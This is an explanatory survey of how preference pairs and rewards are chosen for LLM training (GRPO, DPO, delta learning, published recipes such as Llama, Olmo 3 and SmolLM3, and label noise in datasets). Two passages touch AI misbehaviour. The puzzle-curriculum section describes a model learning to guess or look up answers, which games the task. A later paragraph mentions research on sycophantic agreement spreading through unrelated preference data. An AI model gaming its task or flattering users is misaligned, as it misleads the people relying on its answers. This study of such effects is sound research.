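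Drawing more samples per prompt helps if the model can occasionally succeed. At a 5% success rate, going from 8 samples to 32 raises the chance of at least one success from 34% to 81%. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) gives rare successes more weight by dividing each prompt's update by its number of successes. With enough samples, this maximizes the average logarithm of the success rate, so an improvement from 5% to 6% counts about nine times as much as one from 50% to 51%. The method matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics tests with 16 samples per prompt. It skips prompts with no successes, which Tajwar and colleagues found worked better than using them.

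Sampling more responses does not always produce a success, though. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), a model had to press coloured buttons in a secret order. When the model already found the order 60% of the time, GRPO raised its success rate to 100% within eight updates. With a different order, groups of 256 samples contained no success, and the model never improved.

Partial credit gives failures different scores, which makes comparisons between bad responses possible again. If seven responses score −1 and one scores −0.9, GRPO gives the slightly better failure an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer among eight would get. *CoRPO* (2025) warns that this happens often early in training and on hard tasks, when most responses fail.

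Scoring individual steps by how often they lead to a correct answer avoids rewarding a response just for being less bad than others, but it takes a lot of compute. Singh and colleagues estimated these scores by generating several continuations from points within each response. Their method scored 1.5 points higher than ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates. But the continuations made up 91% of all the tokens it generated, and when both methods generated the same number of tokens, it scored 14.3 points lower.

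Step scores also require some successes. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small model a path-finding puzzle with ten branches of ten steps each, which it never solved. Step scores, better assignment of credit and rewards for varied answers all left the success rate at zero. Estimating the step scores with a stronger model that could solve the puzzle produced a signal, but the trained model's answers degenerated into repetition.

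Mixing in easier prompts worked without any change to the algorithm. When half the training puzzles had five branches of five steps, the model learned to solve the hard ones too. Puzzles with two branches of five steps didn't help, because the model learned to try two branches and then guess. Puzzles with five branches of two steps didn't help either, because the model could solve them by looking up the answer in the list of connections.

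## How published training recipes choose their pairs

Most chatbot requests have no automatic checker, so developers still have to decide which responses to compare, and several have published how they do it. A published recipe shows that a choice works in a full training run, often with hundreds of thousands of prompts. It seldom shows that the choice made the model good, because developers change the prompts, the source of the responses and the training settings together. The stages of training also affect one another. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026), a set of slides about building the Olmo 3 family of open models, describes two fine-tuned models, the weaker of which became much stronger than the other after DPO.

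### Early recipes at Anthropic and Meta

In 2022 Anthropic researchers training a helpful and harmless assistant noticed that their reward models became less reliable when both responses had high scores. The training data contained few responses that good. So about once a week they trained the best assistant they could, asked crowdworkers to compare its responses and added those comparisons to the data. In a controlled test with about 44,000 comparisons in each dataset, crowdworkers preferred the assistant trained on a mixture of old and new comparisons to the one trained only on comparisons of the first model's responses. This supports comparing better responses as a model improves, although the new data may also have helped because its responses resembled those the reward model would later score.

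Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023 and had annotators mark how strongly they preferred one response, using four levels. The table shows the accuracy of Meta's two reward models, each tested on its own kind of pair.

| Annotator's preference | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
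| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

Using preference strength as a target margin in the loss raised helpfulness accuracy by one or two points on the clearest pairs and by about half a point overall.

Meta improved the chat model by rejection sampling alone until the fourth version, then added reinforcement learning. The third version was trained only on samples from the second and became worse at some skills, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then brought back the best samples from earlier versions.

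In 2024, the Llama 3 team kept the four levels of preference strength but trained only on pairs from the top two, discarding those with similar responses. This removed the labels that Llama 2's reward models could hardly predict, and probably many comparisons between good responses too. Annotators could also edit the chosen response, which gave Meta some responses better than any in the original pool.

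### Learning from two weak responses

All these recipes try to make the chosen response good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that this is often unnecessary, because a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when it already writes better than both. They hypothesized that imitating a chosen response doesn't help when it is no better than what the model can already produce, but that preference training on the pair can still make the model better than the chosen response.

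In one experiment, researchers removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B, then trained two Llama models on the rest. In a second experiment, they trained an 8B model to prefer its own responses to those of a 3B model from the same family, so no chosen response could exceed the 8B model's ability. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Model and data | Before | Imitating chosen responses | DPO |
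|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, weak UltraFeedback | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 8B, weak UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 8B, own responses over 3B's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

The gains from DPO were small, but training the models to imitate the same chosen responses made all three worse. Reversing the labels in the last experiment lowered the score to 63.2, so it mattered which response was labeled as preferred.

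A simpler test shows how far a model can overshoot. Llama-3.2-3B normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings reduced that to 4.4. DPO on pairs whose chosen response had three headings and whose rejected response had two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. The model learned from these pairs that more headings were better, and no pair favored the response with fewer.

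Geng and colleagues then tested the idea on a full training recipe. Tülu 3, an open model, had used preference data from a pool of 22 models, with GPT-4o as the judge at a cost of about $10,000. The researchers kept Tülu 3's prompts and starting checkpoint, but took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from a smaller one, and used no judge. Scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

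| Preference data | Chosen model's own score | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The best result used responses from Qwen 3B, which matched the starting model on average and scored twice as high on the MATH benchmark (63.1 against 31.2), so it is not a pure case of learning from weak responses. The 1.5B model is a cleaner test because it scored far below the starting model on both instruction following (44.2 against 71.3) and school mathematics (66.2 against 76.0). Training on its responses still raised the starting model's scores to 72.5 and 79.8, though one programming score fell from 86.2 to 83.7.

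Geng and colleagues tested how much the gap matters by training on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The model got worse with two pairings, which took chosen responses from the 72B model and rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. The chosen and rejected responses both became less likely during training, so the model may have been learning to avoid rejected responses that were much better than its own. A developer who pairs two excellent responses from stronger models could have the same problem.

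### How a model can pass its chosen responses

When two essays are both clumsy but one has a sounder argument, training a model to imitate the better one also teaches it the clumsiness. DPO instead trains the model on the difference between the essays, so the clumsiness they share largely cancels out.

A numerical example using Pan and colleagues' formula for DPO's optimal solution gives the same result. Suppose 60% of a model's responses to a prompt are good before training, compared with 50% of the chosen responses and 30% of the rejected ones. With β = 1, training multiplies the weight of good responses by 50/30 and that of bad ones by 50/70. The trained model then gives a good response 78% of the time, more than the 50% among its chosen responses. If the rejected responses had come from the model itself, 60% of them would have been good, and the trained model would have given a good response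 only 50% of the time. At β = 1, the trained model can have a higher share of good responses than the chosen set only if the rejected set has a lower share than the model had before training.

This helps reconcile delta learning with the finding by Pan and colleagues that the chosen response's quality matters most. Their model improved a great deal by imitation alone, so better chosen responses gave it more to copy. The Tülu model had already learned from human-written and GPT-4o responses, and better chosen responses helped it until they reached its own level but had little effect after that. DPO with Qwen 3B's responses as chosen gave larger gains than imitating the 72B model.

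Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. A classifier has a list of weights θ and labels an input x as 1 when θ · x is positive. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between θ and the perfect weights θ*. Two teachers label random inputs, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's label to the worse one's. When the teachers agree, the pair has no effect. Averaged over all inputs, the update is proportional to

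v = θ_c/|θ_c| − θ_r/|θ_r|,

where θ_c and θ_r are the better and worse teachers' weights. Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles that the student and the two teachers make with θ*. The first steps help if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · e,

where e measures how far v points along the student's existing errors. The left side is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, however bad both are. With many features, two randomly chosen teachers' errors are nearly unrelated to the student's, so e is close to zero. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 features.

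However, the guaranteed gain can be tiny. If the errors of all three classifiers are exactly unrelated, the student in this example peaks at 80.2% accuracy, and training it far past that peak lowers its accuracy towards 57%, below both teachers. The theorem therefore explains the direction of the effect and the need to stop early better than it explains the size of the Tülu model's six-point gain. It also assumes random errors, whereas real language models share training data and patterns of behavior.

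### Olmo 3 and SmolLM3

*Olmo 3* (2025) used this method to train its reasoning model, pairing a response from Qwen3 32B with one from Qwen3 0.6B for each of 200,000 prompts. The developers chose such a weak second model to make the gap between the two responses as wide as possible.

In a development run, training the model to imitate the 32B model's responses lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO raised it to 72.9. The 32B model itself scored 83.2, so its responses were not weak in the sense of the hypothesis. The developers suspect that these responses were still worse than the data the model being trained had already learned from. The benefit of DPO lasted through reinforcement learning, after which the model scored 74.1 with the DPO stage and 71.9 without it.

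For the version that answers without long reasoning, the developers first updated an older recipe with a better judge and newer response models. The new data was no better than the old, and they suspected the responses were now all too good to differ much. They then added weak models to every pool and used the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
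| None | 51.9 |
| Older Olmo 2 pairs | 55.5 |
| New judge and response models | 55.4 |
| Weak models added to every pool | 56.3 |
| Lowest-scoring response rejected as well | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, without a judge | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen3 pairs together | 60.4 |

This is better evidence than most recipes offer, because the developers changed the judged data one step at a time. But each step changed the score by only about a point, and more than two-thirds of the final gain from combining the two kinds of pair comes from a single reasoning benchmark. The results are also limited to pools of mostly good responses, whereas a pool of mostly bad ones already has plenty of weak candidates to reject.

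Pairs with wide gaps also had a length bias. In a fifth of the Qwen3 pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat prompts, the developers kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some benchmark scores after DPO but led to a better model after reinforcement learning. Scores on a chat test and a logic test stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, so the developers tuned the size of the dataset.

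Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) introduced an open model with three billion parameters. Geng and Lambert note that its developers converged on a similar way of making pairs. BestHub's *Smol Training Playbook*, a third-party summary of Hugging Face's training guide, names the same two models, Qwen3-32B for preferred responses and Qwen3-0.6B for rejected ones. It also says that SmolLM3 used anchored preference optimization, a relative of DPO. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced that method and another way to get contrast, in which a stronger model makes small corrections to a weaker one's response. The original and corrected responses can differ clearly in quality while sharing most of their wording, which two separately written responses rarely do.

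### When style reveals the label

A fixed pair of models has a weakness that the quality gap hides. If the chosen response always comes from one model, anything typical of that model's style predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that a rule which looks only at one feature of style can identify the chosen response with accuracy

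½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|,

where p_c and p_r are the shares of the two models' responses that have the feature. If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, the rule is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't weaken the shortcut.

Curci and colleagues took the prompts from an Olmo 2 preference dataset and replaced its judged responses with pairs from two models of the same family. Averaged over several such pairings, DPO changed a one-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model's score by −0.14 points, compared with +4.80 for the original data. But the models trained on these pairs separated chosen from rejected responses more often, and by larger margins, than models trained on the judged data. The margins grew without the answers improving, and the cause seems to be the recognizable styles of the two models that wrote the responses, not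 the size of the quality gap. In one set of mathematics responses, a simple classifier that saw only formatting could separate those two models perfectly.

Drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge, raised the average gain for three of four students. Gemma 2 2B's gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points. The gain did not rise for the fourth student, a Mistral model, and all four remained well below the results with judged data. The nine-model recipe also ranked models by benchmark score instead of size, so the variety of models may not explain the whole improvement.

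These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who raised a 7B Olmo 2 model from 50.0 to 55.0 with a single pair of models, slightly more than its original preference data achieved. The two studies used different students and mostly different pairs. In some of Curci and colleagues' pairings, such as Gemma 27B over 9B, both models were far stronger than the student, as in the Qwen pairings that did harm. But they also tested Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, the pair used in Olmo 3's chat recipe. That recipe also included judged data and a length filter, both of which should make style a less reliable clue.

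The model can pick up more than style from the pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, a 2026 paper whose tests include Olmo 3's chat data, examines how a tendency to agree with the user can spread through pairs unrelated to agreement.

Other work from 2026 still favors wide gaps but refines the approach. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), DPO on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in reasoning quality did about as well as DPO on all 16,500. The gains came from differences in how coherently the steps followed from one another, not from the correctness of the final answer. The LLM-jp-4 developers' best-against-worst rule (2026) also selects wide gaps.

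### What public preference datasets contain

Recipes that try to put the better response first don't always succeed. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five public datasets with one independent reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 data, only 70% to 80% of the chosen responses scored higher than the rejected ones. The fifth, which contains only code, had fewer reversals, perhaps because faults in code are easier to see. In HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, many pairs had score differences near zero.

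Some of the 20% to 30% of pairs that the reward model ranks in the opposite order are labelled correctly, since the reward model makes mistakes too. If 90% of the labels were right and the reward model were right 80% of the time, with independent errors, the two would disagree on 26% of pairs. Labelling by model size alone gives a similar rate of disagreement. Geng and colleagues found that GPT-4o preferred the smaller model's response in about a fifth of their pairs, and relabelling the data with GPT-4o's preferences did not improve the average score.

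Djuhera and colleagues then built a new dataset from the five. They kept pairs in which the prompt was clear, the chosen response scored high, and the reward model also preferred it to the rejected one. The first version, with 170,000 pairs, barely improved a Llama model's score over the Tülu 3 data, from 54.0 to 54.2, and did worse on programming and instruction following. Adding 20,000 pairs, chosen mainly to restore mathematics, code and ordinary information requests, raised the score to 56.0. Most of the improvement came from correcting the mix of tasks, and the reward model's scores could not have shown that the mix was wrong.
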